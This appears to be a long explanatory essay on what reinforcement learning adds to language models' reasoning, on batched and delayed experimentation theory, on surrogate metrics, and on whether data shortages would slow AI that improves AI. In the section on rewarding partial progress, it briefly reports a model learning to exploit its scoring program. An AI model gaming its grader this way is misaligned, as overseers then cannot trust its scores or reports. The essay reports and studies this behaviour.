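They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one training run, tested on 821 mathematics problems that the model hadn't trained on.

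| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

One base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. Its trained version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k for every k.

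One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that reinforcement learning then helps for every k. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the base model's answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found that it had solved 24 of them at least once with sound reasoning. Guessing therefore can't explain much of the result on those problems, but the check was small.

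Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. If one answer in eight to a problem is right, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a right one, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256. The extra training does make the model's answers less varied, so the model loses rare solutions to other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, penalising those answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems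 out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's.

A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model with a success rate of one in 1,000 fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. If training raises the rate to one in 100, the model succeeds at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. Researchers could call this a new ability or a tenfold improvement in an old one. The difference is one of degree, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. It's more useful to ask how rare correct answers were before training.

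The dispute also concerns how long training lasts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, cites a 2025 report by Liu and co-authors that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from and split each gain in pass@1 into three parts. The first comes from finishing more answers within the length limit, and the second from being right more often when the model finishes. The third, reach, comes from problems that the starting model got wrong in eight finished attempts, minus the reverse cases.

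Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five still counted after Yang generated more answers or read the existing ones. ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps, solved two of the five. Its reach would be 6.7 points if the measure included problems that the starting model never solved but on which that model sometimes ran out of space. Across the models, though, longer training didn't predict greater reach.

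The base model's success rate predicts what training will achieve. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 70 physical mechanisms, mostly from atmospheric science, for which a familiar formula stops working under certain conditions. One model gave no right answer in 1,280 attempts for 14 of them, and no version of plain reinforcement learning taught it 13 of those. A second model had five such mechanisms and learned two. In random pairs of one mechanism that training repaired and one that it didn't, the repaired one had the higher initial success rate about 91% of the time.

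Training may also change few of the model's choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems training raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Changing a few tokens can have a large effect because everything the base model writes afterwards depends on them.

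Most of this evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes, and only occasionally lets it solve new ones. The evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yang leaves open whether reinforcement learning would make more new problems solvable at larger scale.

Sharpening can make harder problems accessible. Suppose a problem requires two independent steps, each of which the model gets right once in 1,000 attempts. The model solves the problem once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 50%, it solves the problem once in four attempts.

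### Help that makes right answers less rare

A developer can also change what information the model receives. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The table shows the average number of attempts needed in an ideal case, where the model retains every step confirmed to be right.

| Help | Information it brings in | Average attempts |
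|---|---|---|
| None | Only the final mark | 1,050,000 |
| Hint with the first ten steps | Half of a correct solution | 1,024 |
| Easier versions first, adding one step at a time | 19 more problems with known answers | 40 |
| Partial credit | Where the first mistake is | 21 |
| Restarting from a correct partial answer | Which partial answers are correct | 40 attempts at a single step |

Rewarding partial progress can help when a model rarely produces correct answers. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model started with about a 0.5% chance of producing a target answer. Training with only a final reward failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the chance to nearly 50%. But this requires a reliable way to recognise progress. When Yang rewarded a model for how well it set up physics problems, the model learned to exploit the scoring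 program.

Hints make right answers more common during training, but the model must eventually solve problems without them. Two models in Yang's comparison trained with hints or partial solutions in most of their prompts, and their reach was at most 1.8 points. In Yang's own small experiment, hints about the setup of physics problems changed the model's answers during training, but the model did not do clearly better on new problems than with plain reinforcement learning.

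Ran and colleagues got better results by training directly on the missing knowledge. A few worked examples followed by reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 61 percentage points. In another experiment, a teacher model that had the correct formula guided the student token by token, and accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. This guidance carries far more information than one mark per answer. It may also have helped that often only one formula was missing, which a few examples can supply.

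Cai and colleagues used a teacher and gradually made the problems harder. In each of three rounds, they measured which problems the model could solve within 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the order of the problems, which by itself supplies no solutions.

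Starting with easier problems helps only if the model can use what it learns on harder ones. Yang found that repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28% but didn't improve its results on 293 other hard problems.

Restarting from a partial answer requires only a local simulator, which is always available for text. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that restarts this way and whose running time is polynomial in the coverage per token, which can be far smaller than the coverage for the whole answer. If the best model is at most twice as likely as the base model to choose any given next token, coverage is at most 2 for each token but can be 2²⁰, or about a million, for a 20-token answer. The algorithm requires the best model to have a simple form at every token, which is a stronger assumption than before.

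The algorithm uses rewards to learn which partial answers are worth continuing. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own judgement could guide the restarts. After a wrong answer, the model either went back to a point where it had been uncertain or wrote a critique and tried again. They used 1,024 hard mathematics problems and a budget equal to 16 full answers. For models that had already had further training, this mostly helped or made no difference. Base models did about as well as with 16 fresh attempts, or worse. Choraria and colleagues suggest that a base model's fresh attempts are more varied, so it loses more by concentrating on a few beginnings. An outside check on partial answers would provide new information, but even a proof checker can confirm that the first half of a proof is valid without showing that it leads to the theorem.

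## Trials that run in parallel and report late

A program can mark a language model's answer in seconds, but many experiments take months to give a result. A plant breeder can sow thousands of plots at once but learns the yields only at harvest. With enough land, the breeder is limited far more by time than by plots, so the scarce resource is the number of rounds. A round is a batch of trials whose results all arrive before the learner chooses the next batch.

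### How few rounds a bandit needs

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, work out what a limit on rounds does to regret when there are two arms. With M rounds and T trials, the worst-case regret is of order

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))),

up to logarithmic factors. The table applies this to a million trials, ignoring constants.

| Rounds | Regret | Trials completed when results arrive |
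|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | Only at the end |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,700 and 139,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,250, 44,000, 263,000 and 640,000 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | After every trial |

With one round, the learner has to plan all million trials before it sees a result, so its loss is proportional to T. With two rounds, it can divide the first n trials equally between the arms and give the rest to the apparent winner. If the arms differ greatly, it loses on the order of n units in the first round. If they differ by only about 1/√n, then by the two-point method n trials often fail to show which is better, and the learner can lose about T/√n over the rest of the run. The two losses are equal when n is T^(2/3), or 10,000.

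The same reasoning gives the schedule for more rounds. Let a be the loss that the learner accepts in each round. After t trials, only gaps of up to about 1/√t remain undetected, so the next round can run until trial a√t before the learner loses more than about a. With a close to √T, the rounds end at about T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) and so on. After log₂ log₂ T rounds, the learner has completed about half of the T trials. For a million trials, log₂ log₂ T is between four and five, and squaring the number of trials to a trillion adds only one round.

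No other schedule does much better. If one round is shorter, another must be too long for the data that come before it, and the prover can choose a gap that the learner can't yet detect when that round starts. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the result to K arms, which multiplies the regret by √K. Their algorithm tries all remaining arms equally often, after each round drops those that are clearly behind, and plays only the leading arm in the last round. They also show that choosing each round's length based on earlier results hardly helps, so order log log T rounds are necessary as well as sufficient.

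This schedule protects against the worst case but wastes trials on easy problems. If one arm is obviously better, a learner with immediate results needs only a few trials to identify it, while the five-round schedule uses 1,250 in its first round. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that order log T rounds are enough to match the best possible regret for every size of gap. Ignoring constants, that is about 14 rounds for a million trials.

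Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that checks participants for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. Their schedule would take a year and a half, while a standard algorithm that updates more often could use 56 rounds, which would take 28 years. In simulations with normally distributed results and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, their schedule had lower regret with five rounds than the standard algorithm had with about 50.

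A learner can't always choose the schedule. A farm, for example, has the same number of plots every year, so five yearly rounds would put 200,000 of the million trials into the first, when the learner knows nothing. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, Qiao and Wu (2026) study rounds that somebody else imposes, such as irregular reviews of a clinical trial. They prove a regret bound of order √(αKT), up to logarithmic factors, where α is the largest ratio between the length of a round and the number of trials before it. If one round is nine times as long as all the rounds before it combined, the bound is three times as large as when no round is longer than those before it combined.

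### Trials that start every day

Many programmes start new trials continuously, and each result arrives after a delay. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) proves that if the arms' average rewards are stable, the delay adds a one-off regret of about its average length, counted in trials. A 90-day delay therefore adds about 90 units of regret at one trial a day and 90,000 at a thousand a day, because the learner makes more choices before the first results arrive.

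The added loss can be larger if a result affects how long it takes to arrive. For example, a shop may need longer to verify a large purchase than to record a click, so early results are not a fair sample. When rewards are a weighted sum of n features, this dependence can multiply the added loss by √n, which is ten for 100 features.

Delay adds more regret when rewards can change arbitrarily over time than when their distributions stay fixed, as Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. For K arms and T trials with changing rewards, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the optimal order of regret as √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. With ten arms, a million trials and a delay of 1,000 trials each, the two terms are about 3,200 and 31,600. With fixed distributions, the same delay adds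 only about 1,000.

### How much faster many learners are than one

Often only a crop trial's final recommendation matters, and growing a poor variety on some plots is acceptable. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, ask how much faster K agents can find the best arm than one agent can. Each agent sees its own results immediately but shares them with the others only between rounds.

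Without sharing, there is no speed-up, because every agent solves the whole problem alone. If the agents share results once, which gives them two rounds, the speed-up is about √K, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With R rounds, Tao and colleagues' algorithm reaches a speed-up of K^((R − 1)/R), up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 agents and a fixed amount of time, this makes the group about 100 times as fast as a single agent when R is 2, 460 times when R is 3 and 1,600 times when R is 5. A speed-up close to the full factor of 10,000 requires at least on the order of ln K/ln ln K rounds, which is about four here, ignoring constants.

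The hard problem in the proof has many arms. Half of them trail the best by about 1/4, a quarter trail by about 1/8, and so on. A single learner quickly drops the worst arms and concentrates on those close to the best. A group can do this only as fast as it shares results, and between exchanges its members keep testing arms that their pooled data would already have ruled out. With two arms there is nothing to drop, so the agents can split a fixed number of trials among themselves, pool the results once and get nearly the full speed-up.

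The breeder has less freedom than these agents because no plot gives results before the harvest. The lower bounds therefore also apply to the breeder, if pooling the last harvest's results counts as sharing.

### When each round shows only where to look next

In a bandit, the learner can try any arm in the first round, but in a world with many steps it may need earlier results to learn how to reach the important states. One example is the combination lock with 20 positions and ten possible digits at each. If the learner makes a million attempts per round and gets the results only at the end of the round, it can try every combination of the next six digits, so it learns six digits per round.

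| Attempts per round | Rounds to open the lock |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 1 million | 4 |
| 1 billion | 3 |
| 10²⁰ | 1 |

Multiplying the attempts by a thousand adds only three digits per round. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for worlds whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features. If each round contains at most N episodes of H steps, the learner needs at least order

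H / log_d(NH) rounds

in the worst case. A learner that doesn't know how to act well at one step can't gather enough data about the steps that follow. Huang and colleagues compare this to a treatment with several stages. If the first stage doesn't help, patients may drop out, and too few remain to show which second stage works.

If all the copies in a round must follow the same deterministic policy, the number of rounds rises to order dH, because each round then explores only about one of the dH independent directions. Huang and colleagues give algorithms that match both bounds up to logarithmic factors. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) describes an algorithm that explores in H rounds before the rewards are specified, using order d²H⁵/ε² episodes. With ten features, 20 steps and an error of one unit, that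 is 320 million episodes in 20 rounds, ignoring constants.

In *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues study worlds with few states, where each episode lasts H steps and the learner has A actions. They prove that a learner whose regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes T needs at least order H/log_A T + log log T rounds. Bandits already require the second term, and the first is added because the learner must also find its way through the world. With 100 steps, ten actions and ten billion episodes, the terms are about ten and five. Their algorithm uses order H + log log T rounds, or about 100.

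Better access to the world can reduce the number of rounds needed. With a generative model, the learner could test all ten digits at all 20 positions at once and open the lock after one round of 200 queries. Huang and colleagues note that the bound may also fall if episodes start from states spread over the whole world. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) shows that no fixed number of rounds is always enough, even when the learner can query any state and action and gets exact answers. In worlds without a fixed horizon where action values are linear in d features, the learner needs at least order log log d rounds to succeed with polynomially many queries, though this number grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice.

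These results limit how much extra copies of an AI system can help with a slow experiment. More copies allow more trials per round, but a crop still takes a season to grow. If each attempt at the lock took a year, going from a thousand attempts per round to a million would cut the search from seven years to four, and a further thousandfold increase would cut it only to three. In a comparison of two crop varieties, a thousand times as many plots would reveal a difference about 30 times smaller, but the result would come no sooner.

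### Fast measures of slow outcomes

A learner can shorten each round if an early measurement predicts the slow outcome. Statisticians call such a measurement a surrogate. For example, a doctor may use cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease.

Early signals can guide choices even when they are imperfect. Spotify wanted to recommend new podcasts that listeners would still be playing 60 days later. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that updates its prediction of the 60-day result every day and uses Thompson sampling to choose recommendations. The paper's regret bound improves as the mutual information between the early signals and the final reward increases. If the signals carry no information about the reward, the bound is the ordinary one for delayed results. The system did clearly better in a live test, but Spotify had first trained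 its predictor on complete 60-day records for older podcasts.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days, using 200 past Netflix experiments with 1,098 variants. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. High agreement was partly to be expected, because about 79% of the variants showed no significant effect after 63 days, so a rule that always predicted no effect would have agreed that often. The 63-day outcome was also an average that included the first 14 days. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day data, the predictions identified 65%. Even so, if shorter tests allowed four times as many experiments, Netflix would find about 2.6 times as many good changes, provided that the extra ideas were as good as the old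 ones.

A surrogate is reliable only if the change affects the slow outcome entirely through the early measures, and those measures relate to the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old data. A permanent change can break the first condition by continuing to act after the early measurement. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Most of the 26 experts at the workshop on which the paper draws thought such reversals were rare, though they agreed that systematic evidence is scarce.

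Validating a surrogate requires some slow experiments. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a surrogate gets the direction of an effect wrong at most 5% of the time. The developer needs at least 59 independent long experiments, and more if the surrogate gets any of them wrong. These can run in parallel, so validation may take only one round.

Learning a surrogate from experiments can take more data, because each finished experiment counts as only one observation, however many people took part. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) predicted effects on day 55 at the delivery company DoorDash from effects in the first 20 days. A formula that used all 20 daily figures would need at least 20 finished experiments, and usually far more. They had 196, and fit the formula only to the experiments most similar to the new one.

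Few companies have run that many experiments. Those that have may have stopped their worst ones early, which leaves little data on harmful changes. Noise can also make a useless surrogate look good. If a group happens to contain unusually active users, both its early and its late results will be high, even when the change being tested does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to correct for this by splitting each experiment at random and comparing the early results of one half with the late results of the other.

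Searching for changes that improve a surrogate can break its link to the long-term outcome. One workshop participant described a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. The company then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The experts also expected simple surrogates to do poorly for new products and radical changes. A company that moves to a new kind of change may therefore need another set of slow experiments before it can rely on the surrogate again.

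## Whether data needs would slow AI that improves AI

Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, with each system building a better successor faster than the last. Others reply that such systems would run short of data. Both sides appeal to limits on how much a learner can learn from a given amount of experience, but they rarely use the theorems that state them.

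### Forethought's case for a delay

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a detailed case for rapid progress. Forethought expects three phases. Developers first scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. AI then improves its own software inside a data centre, at an accelerating pace and with little new hardware. Finally, AI spreads to the rest of the economy.

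Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. In a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. In a shortage of quality, it needs better examples of the same skills, such as experts' worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. In a shortage of coverage, it has no data on a skill. For example, it may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

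Forethought argues that although today's algorithms might need millions of recordings of every job, AI researchers would first invent an algorithm that learns a job from about as much experience as a person needs. This algorithm would probably work outside the data centre too, because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks. The AlphaZero algorithm can master either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Human learning evolved for hunting but also works for string theory. Unlike evolution, developers could also test each new algorithm on unfamiliar tasks and keep those that transfer.

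Improving the quality of data is harder. Companies now do this mostly by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. An AI system that has overtaken the best experts has to construct better examples itself. Forethought thinks it can, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but expects this to take more resources.

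Forethought calls the coverage problem inside the data centre a "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the Transformer, the network design they are built on, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement, no such literature will exist, and a model that learns slowly won't master the new design from a few papers. AI could therefore match human researchers on today's methods but fall behind them on its own inventions. To avoid this, it would have to write a large and varied literature for itself or learn without one.

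Forethought would be surprised if all this more than doubled the length of the second phase. It is less confident about the first phase, where it thinks data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

### Delays that multiply and delays that add

Forethought argues that these handicaps are about the same at every stage, so progress would still accelerate even if each step took 50% longer. That conclusion depends on the form of the delay. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table shows how different delays affect ten such steps.

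| Delay from data | First step | Fifth step | Tenth step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 0.75 months | 17 hours | 2 years |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 months | 1.1 months | 26 hours | 3 years |
| Three-month wait at every step | 15 months | 3.75 months | 3 months | 4.5 years |
| One-month wait that doubles at every step | 13 months | 17 months | 43 years | 87 years |

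The paradigm tax plausibly belongs in the second row, because if AI writes the missing literature itself, faster AI will finish it sooner. Waiting for a harvest or a clinical trial belongs in the third row, because faster AI doesn't shorten the wait. The last row describes a system whose gains keep halving while its tests take proportionally longer. Such a system is already making little progress for other reasons.

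The lower bounds don't show which row is right, because they count trials and not the time each trial takes. Most experiments in Forethought's second phase are computer runs, which gives its assumption some support for that phase. The assumption is weaker for the third phase, when AI has to learn about the physical world.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026) makes the opposing case in *The Goodhart Singularity*, and warns that some of its claims are bombastic. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most things. The internet contains a great deal of working code, but for most other jobs it contains descriptions and advice instead of a record of the work, so training a model on it is like training a chess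 program on commentary instead of games.

Reed also argues that better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because the relevant data doesn't exist for many tasks. For example, nobody has a dataset showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Simulation wouldn't help either, according to Reed, because AI researchers can't check a simulation of something they don't understand. Some facts, such as what customers will pay for, also don't exist until people make choices. Reed concludes that broad superintelligence can't arrive until AI works throughout the economy.

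The theorems support part of this, since no algorithm can learn an answer from data that would look the same whichever answer were true. But data on a related subject usually provide some information. For example, physical laws and test results from other aircraft rule out many drone designs before anyone builds them.

Two of Reed's examples differ in whether a program would need new data to improve. Reed notes that Claude can write plausible advice about the card game Dominion without being much good at the game. Because Dominion's rules are public, a program could practise against itself with no new data. Reed's other example is Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game in which players form and break alliances. Its rules don't determine how people will bargain, so a program would have to observe them to find out.

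Even when data must come from the world, the amount needed may be modest. About 1,070 randomly chosen customers are enough to estimate what share of all customers prefer one product to another, to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. Ten thousand unrelated questions of this kind would take over ten million answers. Reed's conclusion therefore also needs the premise that superintelligence depends on very many facts, few of which help to predict the others. The shattered-set proof assumes this kind of independence, so it can't show that jobs in the economy have it.

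The two sides also disagree about how many rounds of data collection AI would need. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and surroundings, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. Some companies would refuse to share such data, but Forethought expects many to agree if the resulting model works only for them. It thinks AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the second phase. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. Reed expects that it would take months of recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that such problems would lengthen the takeoff by several years.

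Six rounds of four months each would take two years, however good the data from each round were. Recordings also have the same limits as other demonstrations, such as showing little about how to recover from mistakes.

Current practice offers Reed some support. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce experts. For example, building environments that teach a model to resist malicious instructions requires people skilled at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. But this evidence concerns today's methods, which Forethought expects AI to replace.

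### How much a strong reasoner can infer from little

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published "That Alien Message", a story about an extreme case of learning from very little data. A civilisation of very clever people works out the physics of a universe outside their own from a few images. They can do this because they have decades to think about each image. Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

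Considering a hypothesis is much easier than confirming it. Three colour frames of 640 × 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits, but only the bits whose distribution differs between Newton's theory and Einstein's can help to choose between them. Over a fall of one metre, the theories' predictions of the apple's position differ by roughly a billionth of a metre. If each frame gives the position with a random error of one millimetre, the divergence per frame is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Choosing with 95% reliability requires a total divergence of 2.65, which would take around five trillion frames. A reasoner could consider relativity after three frames because the theory is simple and fits, but its preference between the two theories would come almost entirely from its prior.

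Two theories that are hard to tell apart with one kind of observation can be easy to tell apart with another. Astronomers had recorded an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. A strong reasoner may need no new data if someone has already made the right measurement for another purpose.

Critics of the story also objected that a learner has to build its hypotheses, which takes computation, or inherit them from earlier learning. AlphaZero reached superhuman play only after practising on a huge number of games. Defenders replied that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so people can't inherit much knowledge, yet they learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. They concluded that much better learning algorithms must be possible.

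The genome's size is weak evidence about how much it helps learning. A short rule can exclude a vast number of hypotheses, and evolution selected the genome over an enormous number of lives. If AI designs a learner with an equally useful starting point, it must also get that information from somewhere, though existing human records could supply much of it.

### The distance between practice and the bounds

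A better algorithm can reduce the data a learner needs, but only down to the theoretical lower bound, so the possible saving depends on how far current methods are above it. For a coin with a five-point edge, an ordinary fixed-length test needs about 1,080 flips and the lower bound is 527, so no better test can do much more than halve the number. By contrast, when a learner is looking for a threshold, choosing which examples to label reduces the number of labels needed from a thousand to ten.

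The gap is mostly unmeasured for the tasks in this dispute. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, cites people as proof that large savings are possible. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its cars. But the teenager already has years of experience of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, so 20 hours is the time needed to add one skill to a very informative prior.

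Learning to drive is also different from proving that a driver is safe. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a new system must drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. This number stays the same however quickly the system learned to drive. A developer can reduce it only by using other evidence, such as near misses that reliably predict fatal crashes.

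Recent progress doesn't show how fast the gap is closing. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate this trend. Reed argues that most of the reduction came from better data instead of better algorithms. Forethought considers it plausible that a large fraction came from better data, and says it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved.

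The theorems also don't show that the remaining need for data is large, because many real tasks have structure that makes them far easier than the worst case. Forethought's claim that learning algorithms transfer is about such structure. No algorithm can learn quickly on every conceivable task, so success on digital tasks shows that an algorithm suits those tasks and suggests that it will suit similar ones.

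A developer can check for transfer directly. If a new algorithm learns 59 randomly chosen real jobs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that it would learn at least 95% of such jobs. The sample is small, and the jobs can run in parallel. But someone has to judge whether the system does each job well, and Reed points out that automatic graders have accepted many software repairs that the projects' own maintainers would reject. In one comparison, these made up nearly half of the accepted repairs.

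### Compute, labour and experiments

Forethought argues that AI researchers can run more experiments without more data because they can use the same data in each one. That is true of training data, but test data become less reliable with reuse. With careful methods, a hundred times as many comparisons require only about ten times as much test data. An AI system can often generate new test problems with checkable answers, so more test data may be easy to get in programming and mathematics.

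Running the experiments is the larger burden, and Forethought counts it as a compute bottleneck. In one example it gives, some algorithmic advances help only in larger training runs, so progress might be half as fast if compute stayed fixed. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. It would halve r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Acceleration requires r to be above 1, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 would end it.

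In AI research, a sample is often a complete training run or an attempt at a long task. The lower bounds then set a minimum amount of machine time, such as the 177 years in the earlier example of a two-point improvement on month-long tasks. The number of trials could therefore still limit AI that improves AI, even if Forethought is right that the stock of data won't stop it.

How much this matters depends on whether research labour can substitute for experiments. Economists describe such relationships with a production function, and a common one is

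progress = (½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where L is research labour and E is the number of experiments, both relative to today's level. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one replaces the other. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(L × E), the Cobb–Douglas function. The table shows the effect of adding AI researchers without adding experiments.

| Elasticity | Progress with 100 times the labour | Progress with unlimited labour |
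|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Small differences in the elasticity thus determine whether a vast supply of AI researchers doubles the pace of research or speeds it up without a fixed limit, and there is no agreed estimate of the elasticity. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa used the same functions to study how much research as a whole speeds up when coding gets faster. If the other work is a strict bottleneck and takes half of a researcher's time, output can at most double even if coding takes no time, because the researcher can at most double the time spent on everything else. The note compares its Cobb–Douglas version to what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes for labour and compute. Kwa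 presents the assumptions and the conclusion as personal opinion, and others at METR disagree.

The theorems suggest why there may be no single elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. With a fixed test, labour can't replace trials once the learner uses each one as well as possible. But labour can still replace trials while better measurements remain to be found. For example, a researcher who invents a more precise test can replace 530 crude trials with six.

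### What the measured pace shows

The best evidence on the current speed of AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not surprise them (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, or 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

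Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

These results count against the view that a data shortage is already holding back AI research. They barely test Reed's main claim, because they come from well-specified tasks, for which a program can generate practice problems and grade the answers. METR also measured how fast capability rose, not how much data each gain took. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, so more data may have contributed to the speed-up.

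OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much its researchers use AI agents and what they produce, including code, experiments and scores on a capability index. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Reed would expect such uneven results, but they don't show that missing data caused the failures. OpenAI has plenty of its own code of this kind, so the failures may have more to do with the difficulty of the work.

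Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. One would expect this if the parts are complements, but the limiting complement could be compute, human judgement or data. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He may have been using the term more broadly, since the article's definition includes AI that helps human scientists build its successors.

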